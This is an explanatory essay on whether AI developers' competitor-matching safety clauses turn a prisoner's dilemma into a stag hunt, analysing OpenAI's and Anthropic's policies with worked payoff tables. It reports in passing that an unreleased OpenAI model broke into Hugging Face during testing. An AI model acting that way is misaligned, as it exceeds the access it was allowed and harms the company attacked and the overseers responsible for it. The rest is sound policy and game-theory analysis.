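# Competitor-matching safety clauses and whether they turn a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt

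## The two games and how an outcome is chosen between them

Several companies that build the most capable AI systems publish safety policies for them. Some of these policies contain a competitor-matching clause, which makes the company's safeguards depend on what rival developers do. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can be used to analyze whether such a clause gives anyone a new reason to hold back. Most of the disagreement is about which of two small games the companies are playing, the prisoner's dilemma or the stag hunt.

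Suppose two companies, A and B, are each close to releasing a new model, but the safeguards for it are running late. These might be protection against theft or tests of whether the model would help someone build a weapon. Each company can delay until the safeguards are ready, but it would lose money and standing, and it would lose much more if the other company went ahead. Both would rather both wait than neither, because an accident at either company could hurt them both. But each fears that the other will not wait. From here on, restraint means keeping the safeguards that the risk calls for and accepting the delay, and racing means going ahead without them.

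The players are A and B. A payoff is a number for how good an outcome is for one player, counting everything that player cares about, including revenue, reputation and the chance of disaster. A player's best reply is the choice that gives it the highest payoff, given what the other player does. A pair of choices is an equilibrium when each is a best reply to the other, so neither player can gain by changing its own choice alone. This makes an equilibrium stable, but it may still be bad for both players.

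### The prisoner's dilemma

Suppose a company that races alone gets 5 and its rival, which holds back, gets 0. If both hold back, each gets 3, and if both race, each gets 1. Each box lists A's payoff first.

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A races** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B restrains, A gets 3 by restraining and 5 by racing. If B races, A gets 0 by restraining and 1 by racing. So A does better by racing whatever B does, and since the table is symmetric, the same is true for B. The only equilibrium is therefore for both to race, which gives each of them 1, even though each would get 3 if both restrained.

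This result does not depend on mistrust. If A knew that B would hold back, A would gain 2 by racing, which is more than it gains by racing when B also races. Better information about B, or a sincere announcement from B, would not change A's best choice.

Many people think AI development looks like a prisoner's dilemma. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) sets out the case for racing to be first to artificial general intelligence (AI with roughly the full range of human abilities) in those terms, then disputes it. The paper argues that racing is not in one's own interest, because it raises various risks, its upside may be smaller than it looks, and it makes opponents more likely to race too. In terms of the table, the paper's objection is that the 5 is too high. It also warns against putting much weight on the particular numbers in such a table, as opposed to their order. The order does determine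 which game is being played, but the sizes matter a great deal once a game has two equilibria.

### The stag hunt

The other game, the stag hunt, comes from a passage in Rousseau's *Discourse on Inequality*. A party of hunters can take a deer only if every man stays at his post, but when a hare runs past one of them, he chases it without concern for his companions. Skyrms (2001), in *The Stag Hunt*, gave payoffs for a version with two hunters. A man who hunts hare gets 3 whatever the other does. If both hunt stag, each gets 4, but a man who hunts stag alone gets nothing.

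| | Other hunts stag | Other hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Hunts stag** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **Hunts hare** | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

In the stag hunt, a hunter's best reply depends on what the other hunter does. If the other hunts stag, stag yields 4 and hare yields 3, but if the other hunts hare, stag yields 0 and hare still yields 3. Both hunting stag is therefore an equilibrium, and so is both hunting hare. Neither hunter wants to exploit the other. A hunter chooses hare because he doubts his partner, or doubts that his partner trusts him.

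The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* uses the traditional names for the four payoffs: reward (R, when both cooperate), temptation (T, for defecting against a cooperator), punishment (P, when both defect) and sucker (S, for cooperating with a defector). In both games, R is above P and P is above S. The games differ only in that T is above R in the prisoner's dilemma and below it in the stag hunt. Some critics discussed in the entry prefer the stag hunt as a model of cooperation because, if the cooperative outcome is not an equilibrium, "the problem of cooperation" has no solution.

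The stag hunt has two equilibria. Game theorists choose between them by payoff or by safety, and the two standards can favor different equilibria. An equilibrium is payoff-dominant if every player does better in it than in the other one. Hunting stag together is payoff-dominant because each hunter gets 4, compared with 3 when both hunt hare. In a symmetric two-player game, an equilibrium is risk-dominant if its action has the higher expected payoff when the other player is equally likely to choose either action. A hunter who gives his partner even odds expects 2 from the stag and 3 from the hare, so hunting hare is risk-dominant.

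How sure must he be, then? If p is the probability that his partner hunts stag, the stag is worth 4p on average and the hare is worth 3. Stag is worth hunting only if p is at least 0.75. This is the belief threshold, and for any stag hunt it comes to

(P − S) / [(P − S) + (R − T)].

P − S is what a player loses by cooperating if the other defects, and R − T is what it gains by cooperating if the other cooperates. Defection is risk-dominant exactly when the threshold is above one half. In the prisoner's dilemma, R − T is negative and no threshold exists. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, restraint has an expected payoff of 3p and racing has one of 1 + 4p, so racing is better even if the other player is certain to cooperate (p = 1).

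*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) applies the same comparison to AI companies, where cooperating means maintaining an acceptable level of investment in responsible development. It identifies five things that make cooperation more likely. One is trust, meaning a higher p. The other four are changes to the payoffs: more to gain from joint cooperation, less to lose from being the only cooperator, less to gain from exploiting a cooperator, and a worse outcome when everyone defects. A promise between rivals could change what the companies expect of each other or change the payoff from racing, but only a change in payoffs can help in a prisoner's dilemma.

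Cooperation is harder with more players if success needs all of them. Skyrms takes this point from Hume, who thought that two neighbours could agree to drain a meadow but a thousand could not. With the payoffs above, even four hunters can be too many if all of them have to stay at their posts. If each of the other three is 90% reliable, independently of the rest, the chance that all three stay is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 0.73. This is below the 0.75 needed to make the stag the better choice, so the fourth hunter should take the hare.

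### Rivalry between states

Political scientists used both games to think about arms long before anyone applied them to AI. The classic treatment, *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978), describes a dilemma in which many of the steps a state takes to make itself safer make other states less safe. Jervis read Rousseau's stag hunt as a story about disarmament. In his reading, every state likes joint disarmament best, then being armed while the others are not, then an arms race, and finally being disarmed while others are armed. All states therefore have the same first choice, but they can still fail to reach it.

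His reasons why a hunter might doubt a partner who wants the same thing apply fairly well to companies. The partner may not understand the situation, may be unable to resist chasing a rabbit, or may be reliable himself but worry about a third member of the party. Voicing any of these suspicions makes matters worse, because the others then expect the speaker to defect. States have the further difficulty that leaders and their aims change, and a government cannot bind its successors.

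One of Jervis's examples shows how easily people mistake one game for the other. In 1903 the British army wrote a memorandum on whether to build a railway towards Seistan, near the border of Persia and Afghanistan, where Russia might build one too. The memorandum covered Britain building alone, Russia building alone, and both building, and its conclusion was to build. Jervis notes that it omitted the possibility that neither would build, which is the R box. Without that box nobody can check whether R is above T, the only difference between a stag hunt and a prisoner's dilemma, so building looks right by default.

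Jervis also thought that how much a state loses by being exploited matters beyond its effect on the expected payoff. A state that can survive being cheated can wait to see what the other side does before responding. Inspection helps in the same way, as does splitting one large exchange into a series of small ones, so that a single betrayal does little harm.

Seeing the other player's move helps a lot in a stag hunt but not in a prisoner's dilemma. If two stag hunters choose in turn and the second can see the first at his post, the second does best to join him. The first knows this, so he goes to his post. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, rational players should have no difficulty in this case. In a prisoner's dilemma played in turn, the second player sees the first cooperate and defects to get the 5. So a company that visibly holds back, at a real loss to itself, may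 bring its rival along if T is below R, but may just hand it the market if T is above R.

### What a promise would have to change

A company that promises to hold back only as long as its rival does is trying to lower the payoff of 5 that the rival would get from racing alone. Racing alone is worth 5 because the other company stays restrained. If the other company soon drops its own safeguards too, the racer has an advantage only until both are racing. If this brings the value of racing alone below the 3 from mutual restraint, restraint becomes the best reply to restraint, and the prisoner's dilemma becomes a stag hunt. How far the value falls depends on how fast the other company responds, which a later section works out. The belief thresholds for a few possible values of racing alone, with the other three payoffs unchanged, are as follows.

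| Payoff from racing alone | Game | Probability of the rival's restraint needed |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Prisoner's dilemma | No probability is enough |
| 2.9 | Stag hunt | 0.91 |
| 2.5 | Stag hunt | 0.67 |
| 2 | Stag hunt | 0.50 |
| 1.5 | Stag hunt | 0.40 |

If a promise is barely strong enough to make joint restraint an equilibrium, each company must be more than 90% sure that the other will hold back to expect to do better by holding back itself. For values between 2 and 3, joint restraint is an equilibrium and is better for both companies than joint racing, but racing is still the safer choice. Much of the disagreement about matching clauses is about cases in this range.

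Repetition alone can turn a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, as Skyrms shows with an example. The dilemma's payoffs are 4, 3, 2 and 1, and there is a 0.6 chance of another round after each one, which gives two and a half rounds on average. Players can either always defect or play Trigger, a harsher version of the matching promise that cooperates until the other player defects and then defects in every later round. On average, two Trigger players get 7.5 each over the whole run. A constant defector who meets Trigger gets 4 in the first round and 2 a round from then on, for a total of 7. Two constant defectors get 5 each, and Trigger against a constant defector gets 4. Since 7.5 beats 7 and 5 beats 4, this is a stag hunt, with a belief threshold of two thirds.

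Which game the players face, and whether they cooperate, depends on the probability of another round. Skyrms notes that below 0.5 the repeated game is still a prisoner's dilemma. On his payoffs, cooperation becomes risk-dominant above two thirds. Between those two values, where his own example falls, cooperation can hold but a cautious player still defects. Skyrms says that the prospect of future rounds has exchanged one problem of cooperation for another, and he does not claim that it solves the dilemma.

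The existence of a second equilibrium does not give the players a way to reach it. If A and B are both racing, neither gains by being the first to stop. Each would have to change its belief about what the other will do, and Skyrms observes that the theory of rational choice, as usually understood, does not explain how or why that would happen. In models of slow social learning, where a large population copies whatever has been working well and occasionally makes random mistakes, players spend almost all their time at the risk-dominant equilibrium, which in Skyrms's stag hunt is hunting hare. He does find exceptions. If one central player interacts with everyone else and changes strategy much less often than they do, a single switch by that player can move the whole group in either direction, and over the long run the group hunts stag about half the time. People in laboratory experiments also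 hunt stag when it is risky. None of these settings is much like a handful of companies that watch each other closely, so they are weak evidence about what such companies would do, but they are reason enough not to assume that players will reach the better equilibrium just because it is better.

People who accept this arithmetic can still hold four views of competitor-matching clauses. Some think the clause works because it removes the gain from racing alone, so each company wants to hold back for as long as the others do. Others think it changes nothing, because companies would respond to one another in much the same way without a written clause, so the payoffs stay the same. A third group thinks restraint becomes an equilibrium, but a company that is unsure of its rivals will still find racing safer. A fourth group thinks the clause does harm, because a company that announces when it will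 drop its safeguards makes dropping them easier for itself and for others.

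## What the companies' clauses promise

All four views are claims about what a company will do when a rival moves, so they depend on what the companies have written down. OpenAI and Anthropic have each published a matching clause detailed enough to treat as a strategy in a game. Each clause sets out where the company starts, what makes it change course, how much evidence it needs, and what it then may or must do. OpenAI has a relaxation clause, under which it starts from restraint but may weaken its safeguards if a rival goes without them. Anthropic used to have one too, but since February 2026 it has had a joining clause, which commits it to restraint only once it has strong evidence that its rivals are restrained. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI also build frontier models, so their conduct can trigger either clause, whatever their own policies contain.

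### OpenAI's permission to weaken safeguards

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, the areas where OpenAI thinks a model could lead to severe harm. It defines severe harm as death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Each area has a High and a Critical threshold. For example, a model reaches High in biology and chemistry if it gives a novice meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI promises not to deploy a High model until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. For a Critical model, it promises such safeguards during development too.

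The exception is a short passage on marginal risk, the risk that a company's own model adds to what already exists. It applies if another developer develops or releases a High or Critical system without safeguards comparable to OpenAI's. If OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" that this has happened, it "could adjust" the safeguards it requires in that capability area, so a rival's biology model could not justify changes to its cybersecurity safeguards. OpenAI must also judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and acknowledge the change publicly. It must keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's and share information to support its claim that they are.

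OpenAI can relax its safeguards only on grounds of risk. Once a rival has released a dangerous model without protection, people who want to misuse such a model can use the rival's, so strict safeguards at OpenAI prevent less harm. The worse the rival's release, the more easily OpenAI can argue that relaxing its own safeguards adds little risk. Losing customers is not a valid reason, so a rival that gets ahead with models below the High threshold does not trigger the clause, however much business it takes.

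The duty to stay more protective than the rival limits how far OpenAI can lower its safeguards. Suppose safeguards are scored from 0 to 10 for how protective they are, OpenAI is at 8, and a rival releases a High model at 3. If the other conditions hold, OpenAI could come down to 4 but not to 3. That would remove only some of the rival's advantage from racing alone. Even if the rival had the same clause, it could not use OpenAI's 4 to justify going below 3, because OpenAI would still be more careful. So the two could not keep lowering their safeguards in response to each other, which is the "race to the bottom" that OpenAI wants this condition to prevent. But the least careful developer would still set the level for everyone else, so a third company at 9 with the same clause could also come down to 4.

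*Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI's post announcing the framework, describes the trigger as a rival that "releases" a high-risk system, which is slightly narrower than the framework's "develop or release". Outsiders can test a model that is on sale but can rarely examine one used only internally, so in practice rigorous confirmation probably requires a release. The clause has no procedure for restoring the old safeguards if the rival later improves its own.

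Rivals can also affect OpenAI's decisions without this clause. The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders, recommends whether the safeguards for each deployment are good enough. It considers the baseline risk from rivals' models that have crossed a threshold, and any public evidence of how the rivals protect them. OpenAI promises to publish its reasoning for major deployments, but it has a specific duty to announce an adjustment only under the marginal-risk clause. Weak safeguards at other companies could therefore make the committee's ordinary judgment somewhat more lenient without OpenAI invoking that clause.

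This clause may not survive OpenAI's rewrite of the framework. In May, OpenAI (2026) called the framework "the foundation" of its approach when it published a separate document on Californian and European legal requirements. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported on 18 August that OpenAI was rewriting the framework because it no longer fitted the systems the company was building. OpenAI had found that a coming model, Astra, might have reached the Critical threshold in cybersecurity, and during testing an unreleased model had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI was still applying the existing framework on 1 September 2026, when it rated Astra Critical in *Path to Astra* and linked to the April 2025 announcement.

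### Anthropic's footnote and the 2026 rewrite

Anthropic had a relaxation clause in version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in force from May 2025. The policy was then built on AI Safety Levels, sets of safeguards that became stricter as models became more capable. If Anthropic could not put the required level in place for a model, it promised to use interim measures that gave the same assurance. If no such measures were available, it promised to withdraw the model from use or delete its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. It also promised to pause the training of any model at least as capable until the required security was ready.

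A footnote qualified these promises. Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if another developer passed, or was about to pass, a capability threshold without equivalent measures and so posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic reasoned that its own contribution to the risk would then be small. If it lowered the safeguards, it would acknowledge the overall level of risk from AI systems, including its own, and invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate.

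Anthropic left itself more room than OpenAI did. It could lower its safeguards before the rival crossed the threshold, it set no standard of proof, and it did not promise to stay more protective than the rival. In the example with scores, the footnote would not have stopped it from going down to 3 or lower. In return, Anthropic committed to political effort. The footnote was attached to the paragraph on policy changes. Those changes needed the Board's approval after consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body with a role in Anthropic's governance, and lowering the safeguards would presumably have gone through the same procedure.

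Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* replaced this arrangement on 24 February 2026. Anthropic said it made the change because of a collective action problem, in which the result depends on what many developers do and no single one can secure it. It argued that if a careful developer paused while others went on with weak protections, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. In the table for two companies, this is the box where A restrains and B races. Anthropic claims that this outcome could be bad for the world as well as for A. It added that the situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for.

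Anthropic was also not quite right when it wrote that its previous policy had committed it to safeguards "without regard to" whether other developers would do the same, because the footnote already let it lower them if a rival behaved dangerously. Under version 2.2, the demanding safeguards applied by default unless Anthropic invoked an exception, whereas version 3.0 commits Anthropic to the most demanding ones only in listed circumstances.

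In the post announcing the rewrite, Anthropic (2026) gave more practical reasons. Tests often could not settle whether a model had passed a threshold, which made it hard to persuade other companies or governments to act. The political climate had turned against regulation. The safeguards for the most capable models might also be impossible for any one company to implement alone. The post cites a report by the research institute RAND that describes its strictest security standard as "currently not possible". Anthropic had put the existing level, ASL-3, in place alone and at reasonable cost. It considered defining the higher levels so that it could easily comply with them, but decided that this would undermine the purpose of the policy.

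The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For models that could help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons, the two are nearly the same. Anthropic will keep or improve its ASL-3 protections, and it expects to meet its own industry recommendation. For models that could automate AI research, the gap is wide. Anthropic recommends that developers make a strong argument that even users backed by leading states could not use the models, or stolen copies of them, to make a catastrophe significantly more likely. Its own plan is to carry out ambitious security research, log and analyze all critical development work, test its models and safeguards, and publish the results. It says it cannot guarantee the rest of the recommendation on its own. The clauses about competitors mostly concern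 this gap.

### The three scenarios in Appendix A

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), effective 8 July, has the same three scenarios as the February text. Two of them apply only to "highly capable" models, so the definition of that term determines when most of the appendix takes effect. In February, a model was highly capable if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one. The July version has two alternative tests. The first is met if Anthropic's models could replace its entire research and engineering staff at no more than about five times the cost. The second is met if the pace of AI progress doubles, plausibly because of automation, and further acceleration is likely. Anthropic also clarified in July that steady or slowing progress would not count, even if it estimated that progress would have been much slower without AI tools.

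The joining clause covers the scenario Anthropic calls "Competitors have strong safety measures". It applies when Anthropic has strong evidence that all competitors who have a highly capable model, or will soon have one, can make strong arguments that catastrophic risk is contained. Anthropic must then delay development and deployment until, as far as it can tell, it meets or exceeds those competitors' overall level of risk reduction. The required level depends on what competitors do, but it cannot be very low, because the duty begins only when their safety arguments are already strong.

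A different rule applies if Anthropic is in the lead, meaning that it has or will soon have a highly capable model and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon develop one. Anthropic will then require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and will delay as needed to get one, until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. This is a matching clause in the broad sense because it depends on how far behind competitors are, regardless of whether they are careful. A later section discusses the incentives this creates for leading companies and those behind them.

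Anthropic calls the remaining scenario "General upleveling", and it is not limited to highly capable models. It applies when Anthropic has strong evidence that a competitor has significantly better protection against a risk Anthropic prioritizes, and Anthropic could adopt something similar at comparable or lower cost. Anthropic will then make a significant effort to match the competitor's protection, but will not necessarily delay anything. Because the cost is limited, this scenario requires little of the self-sacrificing restraint that the two games are about.

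Suppose Anthropic has a highly capable model and two competitors are a few months behind. One publishes a convincing safety case and the other publishes nothing. Anthropic probably doesn't count as being in the lead, because others will soon have such models, and it lacks evidence that all of them are restrained. Neither delay commitment applies, so Appendix A leaves Anthropic free to go ahead in a situation close to what most people mean by a race.

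Anthropic would still have some duties if it went ahead. It publishes regular Risk Reports, which must explain why it thinks the benefits of its models justify the risks. It has further duties if it finds the industry-wide risk high and defends its decision partly by arguing that other companies' models are dangerous anyway. It must then compare its capabilities and protections with its competitors', explain how the comparison affected the decision, set out the benefits of continuing, and describe what it did to encourage regulation. If this argument plays a major role, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy cannot decide alone, and the Board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the report. The current policy, version 3.4, does not contain the old footnote, and this procedure is the closest thing to it. Unlike the footnote, the procedure does not require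 Anthropic to lower a fixed requirement first.

In April 2026, Anthropic added a sentence to Appendix A to make clear that the scenarios do not prevent it from holding back in other circumstances, and that it "would strongly consider" a pause in those circumstances too. On its policy page, Anthropic (2026) described this as a clarification of something that had been true since February. The sentence gives rivals little to rely on, because Anthropic kept the option to pause without saying when it would use it.

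### The clauses as rules of play

The current Anthropic scenarios in this table are in addition to the company's unconditional plans, such as keeping its ASL-3 protections. "Delay" means delaying development or deployment.

| Clause | Starting point | Trigger | Evidence required | What follows | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Full safeguards | A rival develops or releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards | Rigorous confirmation | May weaken safeguards in that area, subject to the other conditions | Relaxation |
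| Anthropic, May 2025, since replaced | Full safeguards | A rival passes or nears a threshold without equivalent measures and poses a serious risk for the world | No standard stated | May lower safeguards; must then acknowledge the overall risk and press for regulation | Relaxation |
| Anthropic, competitors have strong safety measures | No duty to delay | All rivals with highly capable models, now or soon, can make strong safety arguments | Strong evidence | Must match or exceed their risk reduction, delaying if needed | Joining |
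| Anthropic, in the lead | No duty to delay | Anthropic has or nears a highly capable model and no rival will soon have one | Clear evidence | Must have a strong safety argument, delaying if needed while the lead lasts | Neither; depends on the lead |
| Anthropic, general upleveling | No duty to delay | A rival has a much better protection that Anthropic could afford to match | Strong evidence | Must make a significant effort to match; need not delay | Neither; no duty to delay |

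The two types of clause have opposite effects when a company cannot tell what a rival is doing. OpenAI cannot confirm the trigger for its relaxation clause in that case, so its safeguards stay. Anthropic's joining clause does not apply, so Anthropic has no duty to delay.

The outcome also depends on which type of clause each company adopts. If both adopt relaxation clauses, they start restrained, and neither has a reason to relax until one of them breaks its policy. If both adopt joining clauses and can show that they are holding back, each is obliged to continue. But both can also race without breaking any promise, since neither then has evidence of the other's restraint. If one adopts a relaxation clause and the other a joining clause, the first starts restrained, and the second has to join it if the first can prove its restraint.

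Both types of clause provide less restraint as the number of rivals grows. Suppose a company has three rivals, each independently 90% reliable, like the hunters in the previous section. Even with perfect information, a joining clause that needs all three would take effect only about 73% of the time. A relaxation clause that needs only one careless rival would be triggered the other 27% of the time. If careless conduct spreads, restraint would be less likely than both figures imply, a criticism that a later section examines.

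### Permissions, duties and who decides

OpenAI "could adjust" its safeguards, and under the old footnote Anthropic "might" have lowered its own. These are permissions, whereas Anthropic's "will delay" is a duty, although only in the listed scenarios. Neither company promises to race if a rival does. OpenAI may keep its full safeguards after a rival drops them, and Anthropic may keep delaying after its joining clause stops applying. Both therefore differ from the Trigger player in Skyrms's repeated game, who always defects after a betrayal. A rival deciding whether to drop its safeguards has to guess whether either company would use its freedom, and how soon.

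The companies also judge for themselves whether a trigger has been met. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, the company's leaders decide, and a committee of the Board oversees them. The marginal-risk clause does not require an outside body to confirm the facts about the rival. Anthropic acknowledges that it will often lack the information to know whether a scenario applies and will have to use its best judgment. It also notes that developers may have very different ideas of good risk management. It thinks the best solution is for third parties, ultimately regulators, to decide which safety arguments are adequate, but its clauses do not require this.

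A company can be uncertain even about its own models. In February 2026 Anthropic concluded that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the earlier policy's threshold for automating the work of an entry-level researcher, but said that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgment than it would like. To apply the joining clause, it would have to make similar judgments about models it did not build and assess the quality of the safety arguments for them. Terms such as "soon", "strong evidence" and "significant lead" have no numbers attached, so two honest people at the same company could disagree about whether a duty to delay had begun.

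External review provides a partial check. If a Risk Report covers a highly capable model and Anthropic has redacted significant parts of the public version, it must show every section to at least one outside reviewer, except for anything it withholds for legal reasons. It may divide the sections among several reviewers. Reviewers publish comments on the report's reasoning, which would include any comparison with competitors. They can disagree with Anthropic, but Anthropic decides whether to proceed.

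Each company can also rewrite its clause. Anthropic issued nine versions of its policy between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them since February 2026. In version 2.2, it promised to publish changes before they took effect. Since version 3.0, it has promised to publish them on or before the day they take effect, so a rival relying on the wording could learn of a change the day it takes effect.

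## The case that matching makes restraint self-enforcing

On the most favorable view of matching clauses, restraint is self-enforcing if companies keep their clauses as written and act on them. A company that dropped its safeguards would lose what it gained once its rival dropped its own, so no regulator would have to police the arrangement.

### The worked game

In the prisoner's dilemma from the first section, a company gets 5 for racing alone, 3 for joint restraint, 1 for joint racing and 0 for holding back while its rival races. To include the rival's response, we can treat these payoffs as rates that apply for as long as each situation lasts. Suppose the contest between A and B lasts a year, and either company needs three months to notice that the other has dropped its safeguards, confirm it and drop its own. The response lag, λ (lambda), is the share of the contest during which the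 first racer is alone, which is 0.25 in this example.

Each company chooses between two plans. It can match, which means holding back until its rival races and then racing too, or it can race from the start. If both match, neither ever triggers the other, and each gets 3. If both race, each gets 1. If B races and A matches, B is alone for a quarter of the contest and in a joint race for the rest:

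- B gets 0.25 × 5 + 0.75 × 1 = 2.
- A gets 0.25 × 0 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.75.

| | B matches | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A matches** | 3, 3 | 0.75, 2 |
| **A races** | 2, 0.75 | 1, 1 |

If B matches, A gets 3 by matching and 2 by racing. If B races, A gets 0.75 by matching and 1 by racing. It is therefore an equilibrium for both players to match, and also for both to race, which makes the game a stag hunt. Matching turns A's gain of 2 from racing against a restrained rival into a loss of 1.

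Matching also protects the company that does it. A loses ground for three months instead of a year, so its payoff against a racer rises from 0 to 0.75. A therefore needs much less trust. In the first section, the belief threshold was 0.50, with a payoff of 2 for racing alone and 0 for the betrayed company. Raising that 0 to 0.75 lowers the threshold to 0.25 / (0.25 + 1), or 0.20.

### What each company has to believe

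If these are the only two plans, A should match when it thinks B is at least 20% likely to match, and race otherwise. Both equilibria are therefore self-confirming. If both companies expect matching, both will match, and the same is true of racing. A later section covers which equilibrium real companies would end up in.

Joint restraint also requires A to expect B to hold back if A does and to race if A races. If A were certain that B would hold back whatever happened, A would race and get the 5. Suppose A knows that B will start out restrained, and q is the probability that B would respond to A's racing by racing too. Racing is then worth 2q + 5(1 − q), or 5 − 3q, while restraint is worth 3. So A should hold back only if it is at least two-thirds sure that B would respond.

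In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield, all then at OpenAI, describe trust as having the same two parts in games where players take turns. A player has more reason to cooperate the more confident it is that the other player will cooperate if it does and won't if it doesn't.

The need for a likely response favors conditional promises over unconditional ones. If a company promises restraint whatever its rivals do, and they believe it, they can count on the payoff of 5 from racing alone. A condition also deters only rivals that know about it. Williams and Freund (2026), in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organization GovAI, observe that many people took Anthropic's old pause commitment as binding, despite the footnote that let the company lower its safeguards, and that Anthropic did not correct them.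 A rival that read the policy that way would have put q close to zero. OpenAI states its condition in the main text of its framework, but the wording "could adjust" still leaves rivals to guess whether q is above two thirds.

### Why the threat is credible

A threat to match a competitor is easier to believe than many threats because carrying it out helps the one who made it instead of hurting them. Once A is racing, B gets 0 for the rest of the contest if it holds back and 1 if it races, so B does not need to be vengeful, or to feel bound by its own policy, to race.

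This depends on B preferring a joint race to restraining itself alone. Anthropic has in effect said it has this preference, by arguing that the world could be less safe if a careful developer paused alone. But a company that was worried enough about catastrophe might rather lose its place in the industry than become a second reckless developer. If it values joint racing at −1 and restraining alone at 0, it will stay restrained, and a rival that understands this can race alone for the whole contest. On this argument, the company most committed to safety may be the least able to deter a rival from racing.

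Game theorists usually study such threats in repeated games, where the same players meet round after round. A well-known strategy for these games is tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. The political scientist Robert Axelrod studied such strategies with computer tournaments and mathematical analysis. Axelrod (1992), in *Citation Classic Commentary*, summarized his finding that cooperation based on reciprocity can emerge among egoists without a central authority, and that it can be stable if the "shadow of the future" is long enough, meaning that later rounds matter enough to a player deciding what to do now.

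The worked game is equivalent to a repeated prisoner's dilemma with a 75% chance of another round after each round, which gives four rounds on average. Two tit-for-tat players get 3 a round, or 12 in all. A constant racer who meets tit-for-tat gets 5 in the first round and 1 in each of the other three, or 8 in all, while the tit-for-tat player gets 3 in all. Two constant racers get 4 each. Dividing these totals by four gives the 3, 2, 0.75 and 1 in the table. The racer is alone for a quarter of the expected game, just as the three-month lag is a quarter of the year.

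A family of results called the folk theorem generalizes this point. If players care enough about later rounds, they can sustain any pattern of play that gives each of them more than it could guarantee itself whatever the others did. A company in the prisoner's dilemma can guarantee itself 1 by racing, so joint restraint, which gives each company 3, can be sustained. So can A and B taking turns to race, which averages 2.5 each, and constant racing is also still an equilibrium. The theorem therefore shows that self-interested companies could maintain restraint indefinitely, but it gives no reason to expect them to settle on restraint over the alternatives.

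The form of the response also matters when a company makes a mistake. Suppose both companies play tit-for-tat and A accidentally drops its safeguards for one round. In the next round, B copies A and drops its own, while A returns to restraint. A then copies B, and they keep taking turns dropping their safeguards until another mistake or the end of the game. Under Trigger, the harsher plan from Skyrms's example, one accident leads both companies to race from then on. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield note that some forgiveness can prevent an error or a misreading from starting a cycle of distrust. OpenAI's requirement of rigorous confirmation should also prevent some false alarms, although confirmation takes time and lengthens the lag.

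### Who goes first

The result of tit-for-tat depends heavily on its instruction for the first round. Two players who copy each other's last move will forever repeat what they both did first, whether that was holding back or racing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a case with no first move, in which the players can see each other's intentions and each adopts the strategy of imitating the other. Joint cooperation and joint defection are both consistent with these strategies, and nothing determines which the players would get.

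When both companies have relaxation clauses, they start in restraint, while joining clauses let both race without breaking a promise. In the worked game, the companies can stay at payoffs of 3 each with relaxation clauses and 1 each with joining clauses. Williams and Freund describe Anthropic's 2026 rewrite as a change of baseline from the higher starting point to the lower.

The joining clauses give either company a way out of the dilemma if it can prove its own restraint, because the other must then join it. For example, if A holds back first and B needs a quarter of the contest to gather strong evidence of this, B's clause doesn't oblige it to join until then.

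- A gets 0.25 × 0 + 0.75 × 3 = 2.25.
- B gets 0.25 × 5 + 0.75 × 3 = 3.5.

A does much better than the 1 it would get by continuing to race. If B had not promised to join and had kept racing, A would have got at most 0.75. This reward for going first is the best argument for a joining clause.

But B gets more than A, and more than the 3 it would have had if both had started restrained. Each company would therefore like the other to go first, and both race while they wait. The forum post *Most Prisoner's Dilemmas are Stag Hunts; Most Stag Hunts are Schelling Problems* argues that most real prisoner's dilemmas are repeated, which makes them different games because players can react to what has happened. It also describes games in which players prefer different equilibria and may not reach any of them because they do not know which to choose. Two joining companies could easily be in that position.

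A company with a relaxation clause whose rival has a joining clause starts in A's position. It must hold back alone until the rival has the evidence it needs to join, even though the company's own clause may already permit it to relax. If it relaxes too soon, the rival's duty to join never begins, and both race despite having published promises that could have led to restraint.

### What the companies have claimed

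In Appendix A, Anthropic writes that such commitments "may help avoid an inadvertent 'race to the bottom'" on safety. The claim applies to the extent that other developers prioritize safety and invest in "legible demonstrations" (ones outsiders can follow) that they are doing so. Anthropic says it intends to provide these itself. If it does so before its joining clause requires any delay, it could give a rival with a similar clause the evidence needed to join. The demonstrations would have to show actual restraint, which a racing company could not do.

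The word "inadvertent" fits a race in a stag hunt better than one in a prisoner's dilemma, since in a stag hunt each company races only because it expects the other to. But Anthropic claims much less than the arithmetic would allow if its assumptions held, and it calls the commitments "high-level and limited".

According to Williams and Freund, Holden Karnofsky, who led the development of version 3.0, explained Anthropic's reasoning in a long blog post. In the joining clause, Anthropic commits to restraint when its rivals are restrained, which a stag hunter would choose and a player in a prisoner's dilemma would not. This is better evidence of which game Anthropic thinks it is in than its unwillingness to hold back alone, because players in both games would rather race than be the only one to restrain.

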